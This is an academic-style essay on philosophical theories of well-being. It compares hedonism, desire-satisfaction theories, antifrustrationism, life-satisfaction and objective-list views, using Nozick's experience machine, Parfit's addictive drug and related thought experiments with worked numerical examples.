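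Bramble has a similar doubt. When we meet one of the rare people who would welcome the machine, he says, we do not tend to think that it would be best for them. We think they are making some kind of mistake, and not just a mistake about their own preferences. He also offers himself as an example. He doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, but he still finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best. If he is right about himself, his intuition cannot come from that desire. (He may be wrong about himself, though, since people can fail to notice their own desires.)

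Nozick would have agreed with Bramble. In 1989 he wrote that connection with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. He explicitly denied that the machine is defective merely because it fails to give us what we want. On his view, the thought experiment counts against desire theories as well as hedonism.

Desire theorists can reply that Clara should plug in. They say that something can be good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat attractive. Heathwood takes this principle from the philosopher Peter Railton, and it is one of the main reasons for holding a desire theory. Almost everyone wants knowledge and friendship, so it is easy to suppose that these things are good even for people who have no interest in them. Likewise, a desire theorist can say that we pity Clara because we imagine ourselves in her place while keeping our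 own desires.

Others would ask what Clara would want if fully informed, but Heathwood sees no reason to think that information would always remove an unusual desire.

The reply about Clara is reasonable, but hedonists make the same kind of reply about everybody. A desire theorist who rejects hedonism because plugging in seems bad for people has to explain why we should trust that reaction about Ruth but not about Clara. One answer is that Ruth would lose something she cares about and Clara would not, but people who share Bramble's intuition will not think this difference is the one that matters.

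### Heathwood's subjective theory

Some desire theorists would also tell Ruth to plug in. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) reaches a theory of this kind by changing the standard desire theory in two ways.

One change to the preference account deals with desires that do not last. Suppose a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before the party he starts to want easy listening instead. If we play rock and roll, we satisfy the desire he had for decades, but we do him no good. Heathwood concludes that getting something benefits us only if we want it when we get it.

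The other change deals with desires about remote things, such as Parfit's hope that the stranger will recover. Parfit would count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since a fan may care as much about her team's winning as about anything in her own life. Heathwood thinks Parfit gains nothing from the recovery because Parfit never hears of it. It would be more plausible that Parfit was better off if he did hear of it. So Heathwood counts a desire only if the person believes it has come true, and in the simplest version of his theory that belief need not be true.

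He calls the resulting theory Subjective Desire Satisfactionism. On this theory, Ruth is well off to the extent that she wants things for their own sake and at the same time believes she has them. Each such desire adds its strength to the value of her life. If she believes she does not have what she wants, we subtract the strength of the desire instead.

On this theory, Ruth's ordinary life still scores 14, because her beliefs about the novel, her friends and her anxiety are true. Life in the machine scores 10 + 8 + 4 = 22, because she would believe that she has everything she wants, so she should plug in. Subjective Desire Satisfactionism is a mental-state theory, and Hawkins (2016) observes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many people assume Nozick's machine refutes all such theories.

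Like hedonism, the theory has trouble with undetected deception. Heathwood admits that this way of dealing with remote desires fails if Ruth's husband can harm her by having an affair she never suspects. Some philosophers instead keep the standard theory and accept that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

### Why Heathwood thinks this is hedonism

Heathwood argues that Subjective Desire Satisfactionism is the best version of the desire theory and is the same theory as the best version of hedonism. To show this, he has to improve hedonism too.

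He rejects the view that pleasure is a single uniform sensation because he doesn't think such a sensation exists. Even if it did, some people might want peace and quiet more, and it would be odd to say they were not very well off when they always got exactly what they wanted. Like Feldman, he takes pleasure to be the attitude of being pleased about something. A massage is pleasant if the person having it is pleased to be feeling the sensations it produces. The best form of hedonism, on this view, says that we are well off to the extent that we are pleased about things for their own sake, and badly off to the extent that we are displeased about them for their own sake. The value of each pleasure is its intensity, and the value of a life is the sum of these values.

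The two theories now have the same structure. They will be the same theory if being pleased about something just is wanting it and believing that one has it. Heathwood's definition, where p is any state of affairs, is:

*S is pleased at time t that p if and only if, at t, S wants p for its own sake and S believes that p.*

Heathwood includes belief in this definition because a person can want something that is true without being pleased about it. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover, but he would not be pleased about the recovery if he never heard of it. The belief does not have to be true. Heathwood's example is Al Gore, who for a time was delighted to have won an election that he had not won.

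Heathwood discusses two apparent cases of wanting something, knowing that we have it, and still not being pleased. He once wanted Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and hated them when he got them. But he says he stopped wanting them as soon as he tasted them, so he never wanted the taste while he was having it. He also wants to floss his teeth and knows when he is doing it, but gets no pleasure from it. That desire does not count, because he flosses only for the sake of his teeth.

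Heathwood also argues that we want what we are pleased about, even if we didn't want it beforehand. While he was working on the paper, his wife unexpectedly began to massage his shoulders, and he enjoyed it greatly. He says he began to want the sensations as soon as he was aware of them. If she had asked whether to keep going, he would have said yes.

Heathwood argues that we should explain pleasure by desire, and not desire by pleasure, because nobody can be pleased that p without believing that p. He thinks that two basic attitudes could not be necessarily connected in this way, so being pleased must be a compound, with belief as one of its parts.

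The argument for the identity is then short:

1. According to the best hedonism, well-being consists in being pleased about things for their own sake.
2. To be pleased about something for its own sake is to want it for its own sake while believing that one has it.
3. So, according to the best hedonism, well-being consists in wanting things for their own sake while believing that one has them.

This is the claim of the subjective desire theory. Heathwood takes (2) to be true by definition, so he concludes that there is only one theory, not two that always have the same implications.

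Most of the controversy is about (2). Bramble and others who think pleasure is a felt quality will reject it, but it avoids the usual objection to their view, which is that pleasures do not feel alike. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that desire, rather than a shared feeling, unites the variety of sensory pleasures.

The word "want" in (2) is also a problem. In a later paper, *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, Heathwood discusses Feldman's example of Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum. She wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur and is certain that she won't be, but this gives her no joy. Heathwood accepts that the example refutes the simple version of a theory of happiness much like his theory of pleasure. He responds by counting only "affective" desires, which engage a person's feelings, and not desires that may amount to no more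 than having a goal. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, draws a similar distinction between what genuinely attracts us and what we are merely disposed to pursue.

The same change would rescue (2), but it makes the argument less impressive. The obvious way to explain an affective desire is to say that we would be pleased if it came true, but then we need the idea of pleasure to understand the desire. Heathwood denies that this is circular, because he treats affective desire as basic and says that talk of pleasure only helps us pick it out. He may be right, but a hedonist who thinks pleasure comes first could describe Lois just as well.

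### Adding a requirement of truth

Even if the identity claim is correct, it does not settle whether Ruth should plug in. Heathwood points out that we could adjust both theories for truth, as Feldman did with hedonism. They would still be identical, but they would no longer be mental-state theories.

If false satisfactions count half as much as true ones, Ruth would get 5 on the machine for the novel, 4 for the friends and the full 4 for feeling calm, since she really would feel calm. Her total would be 13, compared with 14 in her ordinary life, so she should refuse. But if false satisfactions count for more than about 56 per cent of true ones, she should plug in. There seems to be no way to find the right percentage without first deciding how bad the machine is.

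Heathwood himself sees no need for the change. He thinks that a deceived life can be high in well-being, and that we judge it unfavourably because it lacks dignity, virtue or achievement. A hedonist can give the same reply without relying on the desire theory.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* also makes benefit depend on both mind and world. On this view, satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is aware of what has happened and aware that she wants it. Ruth gains nothing from her imaginary novel, because she cannot be aware of having written a novel she did not write. The machine would benefit her only by making her calm, which is worth 4, while her ordinary life would give her benefits worth 18, before subtracting for her anxiety. So she should refuse the machine.

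This theory seems better than the subjective theory for anyone who agrees with Heathwood about the stranger but is unwilling to plug in. Like the standard theory, though, it gives Clara no reason to refuse the machine, because she wants certain experiences and would be aware of having them there.

### Whether Ruth would be happy

In *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, Heathwood writes about happiness as a state of mind, not about well-being. He is mainly interested in how happy someone is at a particular moment. He quotes John Peck, a former marine who had lost all four limbs. Peck heard that he might receive arm transplants and was happy for a minute, until he realised that someone else had died.

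On Heathwood's initial theory, someone is happy that p if she wants p and believes that p, and the strength of her desire determines how happy she is about it. She is unhappy that p if she is averse to p and believes that p. Her overall happiness at a moment is the sum of how happy she is about each thing, minus the sum of how unhappy she is about each thing. After considering the case of Lois, Heathwood restricts the theory to affective desires and aversions.

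The case against requiring truth is much stronger for happiness than for well-being. Heathwood argues that nobody can go from not being happy to being happy unless something changes in her experience. The standard kind of satisfaction breaks this rule, since a desire can come true without the person's knowledge. Many people think a secret betrayal can make a life worse, but hardly anyone thinks it can make the victim feel less happy while she doesn't know about it. A desire theorist can therefore say that Ruth would be very happy on the machine but very badly off.

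Heathwood's account counts only what is on a person's mind at the time, so the happiness of the woman with the electrode depends on what she is thinking about. Unlike the machine, the electrode gives her no false beliefs about novels or friends, so if she wants these things and thinks about them, she will be unhappy about not having them. But if the current holds her attention completely, and she strongly wants the sensation while she has it, no unmet desire on her mind reduces her happiness, and she will be about as happy as anyone can be.

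The philosopher Daniel Haybron would disagree, because he thinks that even an intense pleasure can fail to make someone happier if it does not move her deeply. Heathwood recognises that this is a problem for his theory as well as for hedonism, and gives the example of a person who enjoys a saltine cracker in a waiting room. Feldman replies that the cracker does make the person a little happier, but only for a moment, which is why we overlook it. The electrode would be a useful test of this reply, since its pleasure would be neither slight nor brief. If people still hesitated to call the woman happy, Feldman would need another explanation.

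### Acquiring a desire to plug in

Lowe and Stenberg have another objection, which applies even to people like Ruth. They ask whether someone who accepts the desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in.

Suppose that Ruth accepts the standard theory, wants her life to go as well as possible, and can take a pill that will make her want to be on the machine for its own sake. If the pill doesn't change her other desires, the machine will still score −14 for those, plus the strength of the new desire. Her ordinary life scores 14, so the machine is better if the new desire has a strength above 28. If the pill also removes her desires for a novel and for friends, and we count only the desires she has at the time, the new desire needs a strength of only just over 10. Either way, if the new desire would be strong enough, the theory implies that Ruth has a reason to take the pill and plug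 in, even though her original desires counted against the machine.

One reply is that people often cultivate desires in order to satisfy them, and we usually think this is sensible. A lonely man might take up chess so that he has something to look forward to each week. If there is nothing wrong with that, a critic must explain what is wrong with Ruth's pill without assuming that the machine is bad for her, since that is the point in dispute. But the chess player is adding something to his life, while Ruth would be giving up most of what she cares about, so the objection is more serious if she has to lose her old desires. *The Desire Machine* and Parfit's example of an addictive drug raise the same problem without an experience machine.

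A desire theorist can also require the new desire to be of the right kind. Ruth would be taking the pill as a means to a better life, but if she wanted the machine only as a means, satisfying that desire would not count. It also might not count if the pill gave her an urge to plug in without making the machine attractive to her. These requirements make the plan harder to carry out, but they do not show that anything would be wrong with it if it worked.

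The plan also depends on which desire theory Ruth accepts. On the subjective theory, she already has reason to plug in, and the pill would make things worse. Once on the machine, she would believe she was at her desk writing a novel. If she still wanted to be on the machine, she would believe this desire had not come true, and her score would fall from 22 by the strength of the desire. So the pill is tempting only on theories, such as the standard one, on which a desire can come true without the person's knowledge.

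Theorists who ask which whole life Ruth most wants can reply more directly. She now most wants a life in which she really writes and really has friends, and the pill would take her away from that life. This gives her a reason not to take the pill only if her present preferences have more authority than those she would have afterwards. If she took it, she might most want a life on the machine, and she would then be leading the life she most wanted.

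## Changing desires so that they are easily satisfied

People can satisfy their desires by changing the world or by changing the desires. Ruth can write the novel she has in mind, or she can give up that desire and want what she already has. If she came to want her abandoned manuscript and her anxious evenings as they are, all her desires would be satisfied without an experience machine, and she would not be mistaken about anything.

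The device in *The Desire Machine* would change Ruth's desires so that they are easily satisfied. Forrester uses the case as an objection to the preference-satisfaction account. A requirement of truth can give Ruth a reason to refuse the experience machine, but not this device, because its patient really does get everything she wants. Hedonism also recommends the operation, because the patient's experience is uniformly positive, and so does Heathwood's subjective theory, because she correctly believes that she has what she wants.

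Forrester thinks it is clear that nobody should have the operation, in the sense that it would not in fact be good for the patient. He sets aside its effects on other people and what her evidence suggested beforehand. He even thinks this machine is arguably worse than Nozick's experience machine, because we pity the patient for the kind of person she has become, whereas we pity the experience machine's user for her circumstances.

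Some of that pity may come from her lethargy. Someone who approves of whatever happens will presumably lose her job and her health, and readers may find this hard to ignore even though she approves of it. An older example of Parfit's avoids the problem because it adds only one desire and leaves the rest of the person's life unchanged.

### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. From then on, she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, and neither are the injection and its after-effects. If she had to wait more than an hour, the desire would become very painful, but Parfit gives her ample supplies, so she never has to wait that long. She spends the rest of each day as she did before.

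Most people would decline Parfit's addictive drug, and would regret the addiction if he injected them anyway. But they might only mildly dislike being addicted and having to carry the drug around. The craving is much stronger, and it is satisfied every morning. On a summative theory, which adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, the injection therefore makes the addict better off. Parfit finds this implausible, since she gets no pleasure from any of it.

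The obvious fix is to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that great pain is not bad for the person who feels it. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, but she would prefer not to have this desire, because the state would not be painful if she did not mind it. Her desire would therefore be ignored.

Parfit's own solution is a global theory, which counts only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole. The addict would rather not be addicted, both before and after her first injection. Her morning cravings do not count separately, because she already considered them in forming this preference.

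In an invented example, a woman's satisfied desires in an ordinary week have a total strength of 60, and her frustrated desires have a total strength of 20. A drug would replace all these desires with a single craving of strength 10, which she would satisfy every day.

- Ordinary week: 60 − 20 = 40
- Week with the craving: 7 × 10 = 70

On the summative theory, the life with the craving is better for her. If she also regretted the addiction with a strength of 3 every day, the second total would fall by 21, from 70 to 49, which is still more than 40. The regret would have to be stronger than about 4.3 a day to change the result. On a global theory, these totals don't matter. If she prefers the ordinary life, whichever life she is leading, that life is better for her.

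This drug does more damage than Parfit's, which leaves the addict's other desires in place. I changed the example so that the drug displaces those desires, because an induced craving is most worrying when the addict has no others left.

Changing the method of addition does not solve the problem, because the craving scores higher than the ordinary week on all four methods that Hemmerich (2023) distinguishes in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*.

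| Method | Ordinary week | Craving | No desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires only | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| Satisfied as a share of all desires | 0.75 | 1 | undefined |
| Frustrated desires only | −20 | 0 | 0 |

### Heathwood's defence of adding up

In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood thinks Parfit's example fails. He doubts that anyone could strongly want an injection, keep wanting it while knowingly receiving it, and get no pleasure from it. Parfit explains pleasure in terms of wanting an experience while having it, so by his own account the injections should be pleasant. But if they are pleasant and harmless, it is hard to see how the drug differs from a new food that someone comes to crave and can always get, such as morning coffee or an apple a day. Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" distorts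 our judgement, because psychologists apply it only where there is distress or harm.

The woman still wishes she were not addicted. Heathwood compares her to someone whose strict religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It would be best for this second person to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she may as well enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker wish not to have them.

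Heathwood could also reply that satisfying a desire benefits us only if we are genuinely attracted to what we desire. If the morning craving makes the woman reach for the syringe without making the injection attractive to her, satisfying the craving would do her no good.

These replies seem to me to answer the objection from Parfit's original drug, but they help less with the drug that displaces every other desire. The coffee drinker keeps her friends and her work, while the woman in the illustration now cares only about the next injection. Heathwood could still say that she is well off, if the injections attract and please her enough. He would then be accepting as good much the same life that a hedonist accepts in the case of the woman with the electrode.

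Heathwood also objects that Parfit never makes clear what a global preference is. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires matter more to a person than one of that kind, but it is not about his whole life. If it counts as global because it concerns a part of his life considered as a whole, then an addict's craving for this morning's injection also counts, since she can consider the injection as a whole too.

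Parfit gives a further argument for global theories. He compares fifty wonderful years with an endless life that is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. Parfit would prefer the fifty years, but if we add up satisfied desires, the endless life must eventually rank higher, because each extra day adds a little.

Heathwood replies by connecting the two lives through a series of small steps. The first step replaces the fifty years with a hundred years that are 95 per cent as good at each moment. The longer life seems better, and its total is 1.9 times as large. Each further step doubles the length again, with another small loss of quality. After about ninety steps, each moment is only one per cent as good as at the start, but every step has seemed to be an improvement. If each life is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first. Someone who prefers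 each life to the one before it but still prefers the first to the last has circular preferences. A global theory must either disregard one of these preferences or contradict itself.

This is a good argument about the length of a life, but it is less useful for the craving. The lives Heathwood describes get worse gradually and keep much the same desires, whereas the drug replaces all the woman's desires at once.

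### Counting only frustration

The last row of the table is the doctrine that Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, calls antifrustrationism. Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, frustration is bad, and satisfaction only prevents or removes it. One reason to believe something like this, given in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, is that an interest gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it. If I am thirsty, I have a reason to drink, but I have no reason to eat salt so that I can be thirsty and then drink.

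Heathwood (2016) quotes nearly the opposite advice from Plato's *Gorgias*, that we should let our desires grow as large as possible and then satisfy them all.

Antifrustrationism gives a plausible answer about Parfit's original drug. It implies that the satisfied cravings add nothing to the addict's life and that her regret makes it slightly worse, so Parfit has not benefited her. But a drug that displaces her other desires also removes 20 units of frustration, so antifrustrationism favours it. It would equally favour a drug that left her with no desires at all. Forrester's patient, who has no unsatisfied desires, also gets the best possible score.

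Hemmerich objects with the case of Beth, who is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She can try to escape through a tunnel, which would probably succeed, or take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. Her other desires would be about as frustrated outside prison as inside. Suppose her desire for freedom has a strength of 10 and the tunnel has a 90 per cent chance of success. If we count only frustration, the tunnel has an expected value of −1 and the pill a value of 0, so she should take the pill. If we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, the tunnel has an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8 and the pill still has a value of 0, so she should try to escape.

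Hemmerich also describes Anna, who is so depressed that she wants only to lie in bed all day, which she does. Antifrustrationism implies that nobody could be better off than Anna, and so does the method that measures satisfied desires as a share of all desires.

Under antifrustrationism, even one weak frustrated desire gives a life a negative score. If zero marks the point above which a life is worth living, no life with any frustration in it is worth living. Fehige accepts this. Peter Singer once suggested setting zero at some moderate amount of frustration instead, but he conceded that this looks ad hoc. If only the absence of frustration makes a life go well, it is hard to say why any particular amount should be acceptable.

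Hemmerich thinks the other methods, which do count satisfying a new desire as good for a person, face a problem that is nearly as bad. On all of them, a person can usually benefit by forming desires that have already come true. In his example, Gertrude forms the desire at eighty to live past seventy, and then the desires to live past sixty-five, sixty, and fifty-five. It is hard to believe that her life gets better each time. Feeling grateful for her long life might well be good for her, but Hemmerich asks us to imagine that she has the desires without the gratitude.

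A theorist could exclude desires that are already satisfied when a person forms them. Hemmerich replies with the example of Dorothy, who strongly wants to live past fifty. Under this rule, satisfying her desire benefits her if she forms it one second before her fiftieth birthday, but not if she forms it on the birthday itself. One second does not seem important enough to determine whether she benefits. A global theory does not help either, because a preference for living past seventy is about as global as a preference could be.

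### Earlier and later desires

A person might oppose a change in her desires beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Forrester considers two standards for judging whether such a change is good for her, and finds problems with both.

One way to judge the change is by her desires before it, just as we judge most decisions by the desires we have when we make them. But people tend to pursue what they desire, so if she loses a desire, she becomes less likely to get what she wanted. By this standard, almost any loss of a desire looks like a mistake, even when a child stops wanting to be an astronaut.

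The other standard is what she wants after the change. Forrester supposes that someone can acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Whichever desire she acquires, she will then favour that one, so something else has to settle the choice. The obvious way to choose is by how easily she could satisfy each desire, which favours woodworking. But if easily satisfied desires are better, desires that are already satisfied are best, and this reasoning leads to the desire machine.

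Parfit thinks we must take account of the preferences a person would have in each alternative. Suppose someone stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad that he did. It does not follow that he chose the better evening, because if he had gone to a party, he might have been glad of that instead. If we relied only on the preference he ended up with, whichever evening he chose would count as the better one. Parfit suggests comparing the strength of the preferences he would have in each case. If he would be very glad to have stayed at home but only mildly glad to have gone out, staying at home gives him the better evening.

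Heathwood accepts this approach and an uncomfortable conclusion that it leads to. Suppose your present life is a fine one with some disappointments, and a billionaire offers to move you to a city that does not appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that does not interest you. You would never see your present friends or family again. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of the desires you would have while leading it.

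Heathwood says he would refuse without hesitation, but he believes the new life would be better for him. He points out that we cannot judge every possible life by our present desires. Someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine might love it once she tasted it, and it would be odd to deny that the meal was better for her than her usual one. Judging by people's actual desires also leads to contradiction in the billionaire's case, because the new life counts as worse for you than your old one if you refuse it, but better if you accept it.

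Heathwood explains why his refusal is not irrational by denying that a rational person must always aim at what is best for herself. This position is coherent, but it does not help an agent who seeks only her own happiness. She should accept the billionaire's offer, and also any device that would satisfy still more of her later desires. The claim that the new life would be better for her is also in tension with one of the main reasons for holding a desire theory, the idea that nothing can be good for a person if it does not appeal to her. When she has to choose, the new life does not appeal to her at all, and it will do so only after the pill has worked.

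Others draw the opposite conclusion. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a similar pill, which would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves for greater satisfaction over her lifetime. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she prefers to honour the attachments she has. This fits what most people would say about their own families. But a general defence of the view has to explain why present attachments should carry this weight when a child's ambition to be an astronaut does not.

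### Adaptive preferences

Even without a pill, people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot get. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this unintended adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible.

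Adaptive preferences are a serious problem for anyone who measures well-being by satisfied desires. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may come to expect very little. A woman who has never had enough food, any schooling or a say in her marriage might tell an interviewer that she is content. If her desires have shrunk to fit her life, a summative theory may imply that she is doing well, and that giving her ambitions she could not fulfil would harm her.

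Rejecting all such adjustments would be wrong. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to care about chess has adapted her desires to what she can do, and she seems better off for it. Sen and Nussbaum object to contentment that comes from having too little, but we need some standard other than the desires people are left with to judge what counts as too little. We also need to know whether better options were available. The runner cannot regain the use of her legs, but Beth has a better option in the tunnel.

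Antifrustrationism cannot explain the difference between Beth and the runner, since both lose a frustrated desire. The other ways of adding up can explain part of it, because Beth would gain more by satisfying her desire than by losing it, an option the runner does not have. But these methods cannot explain what is wrong with a pill that gave Beth many strong new desires for things that prisons provide.

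### Global preferences and life satisfaction

Parfit's global theory gives the right answer about the addict because, in his example, she would rather not be addicted whichever life she leads. A more sophisticated drug could make her want to be someone who lives for the next injection. Suppose she would prefer her ordinary life with a strength of 6 if she never took the drug, and the addicted life with a strength of 9 if she did. If we compare the two strengths as Parfit does for *King Lear* and the party, the addicted life is better for her. The desire machine would have the same effect, since its patient approves of everything that happens, including having had the operation.

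A global theorist could insist that only preferences from before the operation count, but that brings back the problem of the child who wants to be an astronaut.

Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that this weakness extends to a popular way of measuring well-being. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the British Treasury uses the answers as its main measure of well-being when it appraises policies. Some philosophers also hold a life-satisfaction theory, on which a person's well-being consists in her own judgement of how her life is going. They usually present it as an alternative to desire theories, but Plant thinks it is the same as the global desire theory, because a person can judge how her life is going only by comparing it with how she wants it to go overall.

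The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguished desire satisfaction, which involves getting what you want, from life satisfaction, which involves thinking that you are getting it. Plant replies that some versions of each theory don't fit this distinction. Heathwood's desire theory requires only the belief that you are getting what you want, and L. W. Sumner, the leading defender of the life-satisfaction theory, requires the person to be correctly informed.

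Plant's main objection is that well-being becomes whimsical. Suppose you decided yesterday that the only thing that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy. You have, so you concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that the only thing that matters is being King of England, which you are not. If your judgement determines your well-being, it fell from the highest possible level to the lowest overnight, although only your opinion changed. It would also be foolish to spend years looking for love or a better job, since you could reach the maximum at once by changing your standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, says that Plant has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true.

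Sumner's theory has some protection against this, because it counts a person's satisfaction only if it is authentic, meaning that she is properly informed and nobody has manipulated her into it. That would exclude many adaptive preferences, and perhaps also the complacency pill. Plant replies that someone can know all the facts, think for herself and still judge her life by an absurd standard, so that she might decide it is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

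The objection seems stronger against judgements than against desires. Announcing that only philosophy matters would not stop me from wanting other things. If a global preference is a real desire, it will usually survive a change of opinion, so the two theories may not be quite as similar as Plant suggests. A desire theorist can therefore reply that whimsical people cannot change their deepest preferences at will, but this reply doesn't work against the desire machine, which would change those preferences by surgery.

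Plant has another objection, which applies to both theories. A dog cannot form a view of its life as a whole. If well-being consists in such views, or in the satisfaction of preferences about whole lives, then nothing can be good or bad for a dog, and setting fire to one does not harm it. Summative theories avoid this problem because a dog can have particular desires, such as wanting its dinner. The global theory is therefore more plausible than summative theories about Parfit's addict but much less plausible about animals.

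### Coherence and fitting desires

Forrester considers two ways in which a desire theorist might resist the desire machine.

The first reply is that a change of desires is rational only if it makes them more coherent. A person should not, for example, want both a thing and its opposite, want an end but not the means to it, or want something while wanting not to want it. Someone who gradually removes such conflicts ends up with desires that have grown out of her old ones. The desires the machine installs may be coherent with one another, but they don't grow out of anything the patient wanted before.

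*The Desire Machine* raises several difficulties for this reply. When we revise our beliefs, observation keeps supplying new evidence from outside, but it is unclear what would supply such evidence for desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey suggests using people's judgements about lives they have actually lived, but the patient would judge her life after the operation to be excellent. Coherence is also a poor guide to which changes are good. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, and a person with no desires has no conflicting ones but would be better off with some. A bad desire can also cohere with a person's other desires, as Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia largely did.

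Forrester's third difficulty is that coherence could show only that the patient ought not to have the operation. It could not show that she would be worse off afterwards, because more of her desires would still be satisfied. Heathwood accepts this kind of difference between what a person ought to choose and what is better for her when he turns down the billionaire. Forrester finds it puzzling that a person thinking only of her own good ought to refuse the life that is better for her.

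Forrester's own solution is to assess desires, like fears and beliefs, by whether they are fitting. It is fitting to fear something if it could harm you, and to believe something if it is true. He says that it is fitting to want something if it is desirable, and that a satisfied desire benefits you more the more fitting it is. In the illustrative week, suppose that the ordinary desires are 80 per cent fitting and the craving is 10 per cent fitting. If we count only satisfied desires, as Forrester does, the ordinary week is worth 60 × 0.8 = 48 and the week with the craving is worth 70 × 0.1 = 7. The desire machine also does badly, because its patient's desires are unfitting. She wants every injustice that occurs, and she wants nothing to change.

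A desire theorist who accepts this gives up the claim that her desires determine what is good for her. Forrester thinks she gives up less than it seems, because what is desirable can vary between individuals. For example, it is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food. This allows for differences of taste and temperament, but it still means someone can be wrong about what to want, even when all her desires agree.

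I think Forrester is right that the machine he describes would do badly on this view, but a more selective one might not. It could leave the patient indifferent to injustice and make her want only the fitting things she already has, such as her health, her friends and the view from her window. Forrester could object that she also ought to want justice, but his formula adds up the desires she has and subtracts nothing for those she lacks. To explain why she would be missing something, he would have to say that some things are worth having even for a person who has stopped wanting them.

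## The view that a good life needs more than experience

An objective-list theorist could say a patient was missing something even if a desire machine left her wanting only good things she already had. List theorists object similarly to the electrode and the experience machine, and Plato made an early version of the objection.

### Plato's mollusc

In Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be willing to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then describes this life without anything that belongs to the mind. Without true opinion, Protarchus could not think he was enjoying himself even while he was. Without memory he could not recall past pleasures, and without the power to calculate he could not look forward to future ones. Socrates says this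 would be the life of a mollusc or an oyster, and Protarchus admits that he has no answer.

Socrates then describes a life of complete knowledge and perfect memory with no pleasure or pain in it. Protarchus doesn't want that life either, and he thinks everyone would prefer a life that combined the two. The argument against pleasure is:

1. Anyone who has the good needs nothing further.
2. Someone who had pleasure without thought would need something further.
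3. So pleasure is not the good.

A hedonist can question (2). Memory and foresight usually bring people more pleasure, so Protarchus may want them for the sake of pleasure. If the mollusc's pleasure were already as great as any could be, memory and foresight would add nothing. The point about not knowing that one is enjoying oneself is harder to explain away, but a baby can presumably enjoy its milk without forming any opinion about it. Premise (1) is also very demanding. If more pleasure is always better, nobody ever has enough of it, but pleasure might still be the only thing that is good for us.

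The woman with the electrode would keep her memory and judgement and would know how much she was enjoying herself, so she would not be quite like Plato's mollusc. His argument applies to her only if the stimulation absorbs her so completely that she never uses her memory or judgement.

### Nozick's three reasons

Users of Nozick's experience machine have plenty to think about and remember, so critics need a different objection. Nozick gave three reasons for staying out. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Often, he thought, they want the experience only because they want to do the thing. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he called someone who has spent years in the machine's tank an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Third, they want to be open to a reality deeper than anything people can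 construct. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality.

Nozick's claim about character is the easiest of these to doubt. Suppose a woman in the tank seems to see a child drowning in a river and jumps in. She may still be brave even though there is no river, depending on whether she decided to jump or the machine merely gave her the experience of deciding. In 1989 Nozick wrote that a person on the machine would apparently make no choices. That supports his claim about the machine he described, but not about one that let its users choose.

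Nozick also imagined machines that would meet some of these complaints. A transformation machine turns people into the sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine produces in the world whatever results they would have produced. Suppose Ruth, who wanted to write a good novel, uses both and then plugs into the experience machine. She has the character of a serious writer, a good novel appears in the shops, and she has the experience of writing it, but she did not write it. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us, and he suggested that we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality.

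The electrode also leaves the woman with nothing to do, but she isn't deceived, because she can see the room she is in and knows why she feels as she does.

### What each theory finds missing

Objective-list theories are usually pluralist. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, defines pluralism as the view that there are at least two basic goods or bads. A theorist may simply list the goods or try to explain why they belong together. Perfectionists, for example, say that what is good for us is to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature. This gives them a reason to include knowledge and achievement but makes pleasure harder to include, since a person can enjoy a warm bath without exercising any significant capacity.

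A list of goods that leaves out experience altogether seems to imply that a creature without consciousness could have a good life. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature of this kind that behaves exactly as we do. It could apparently make discoveries, raise children and keep its promises. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* starts from the strong intuition that a zombie's life is never good or bad for the zombie, and finds considerable drawbacks in every way of explaining or rejecting this intuition. If the intuition is right, achievements benefit only someone who is conscious.

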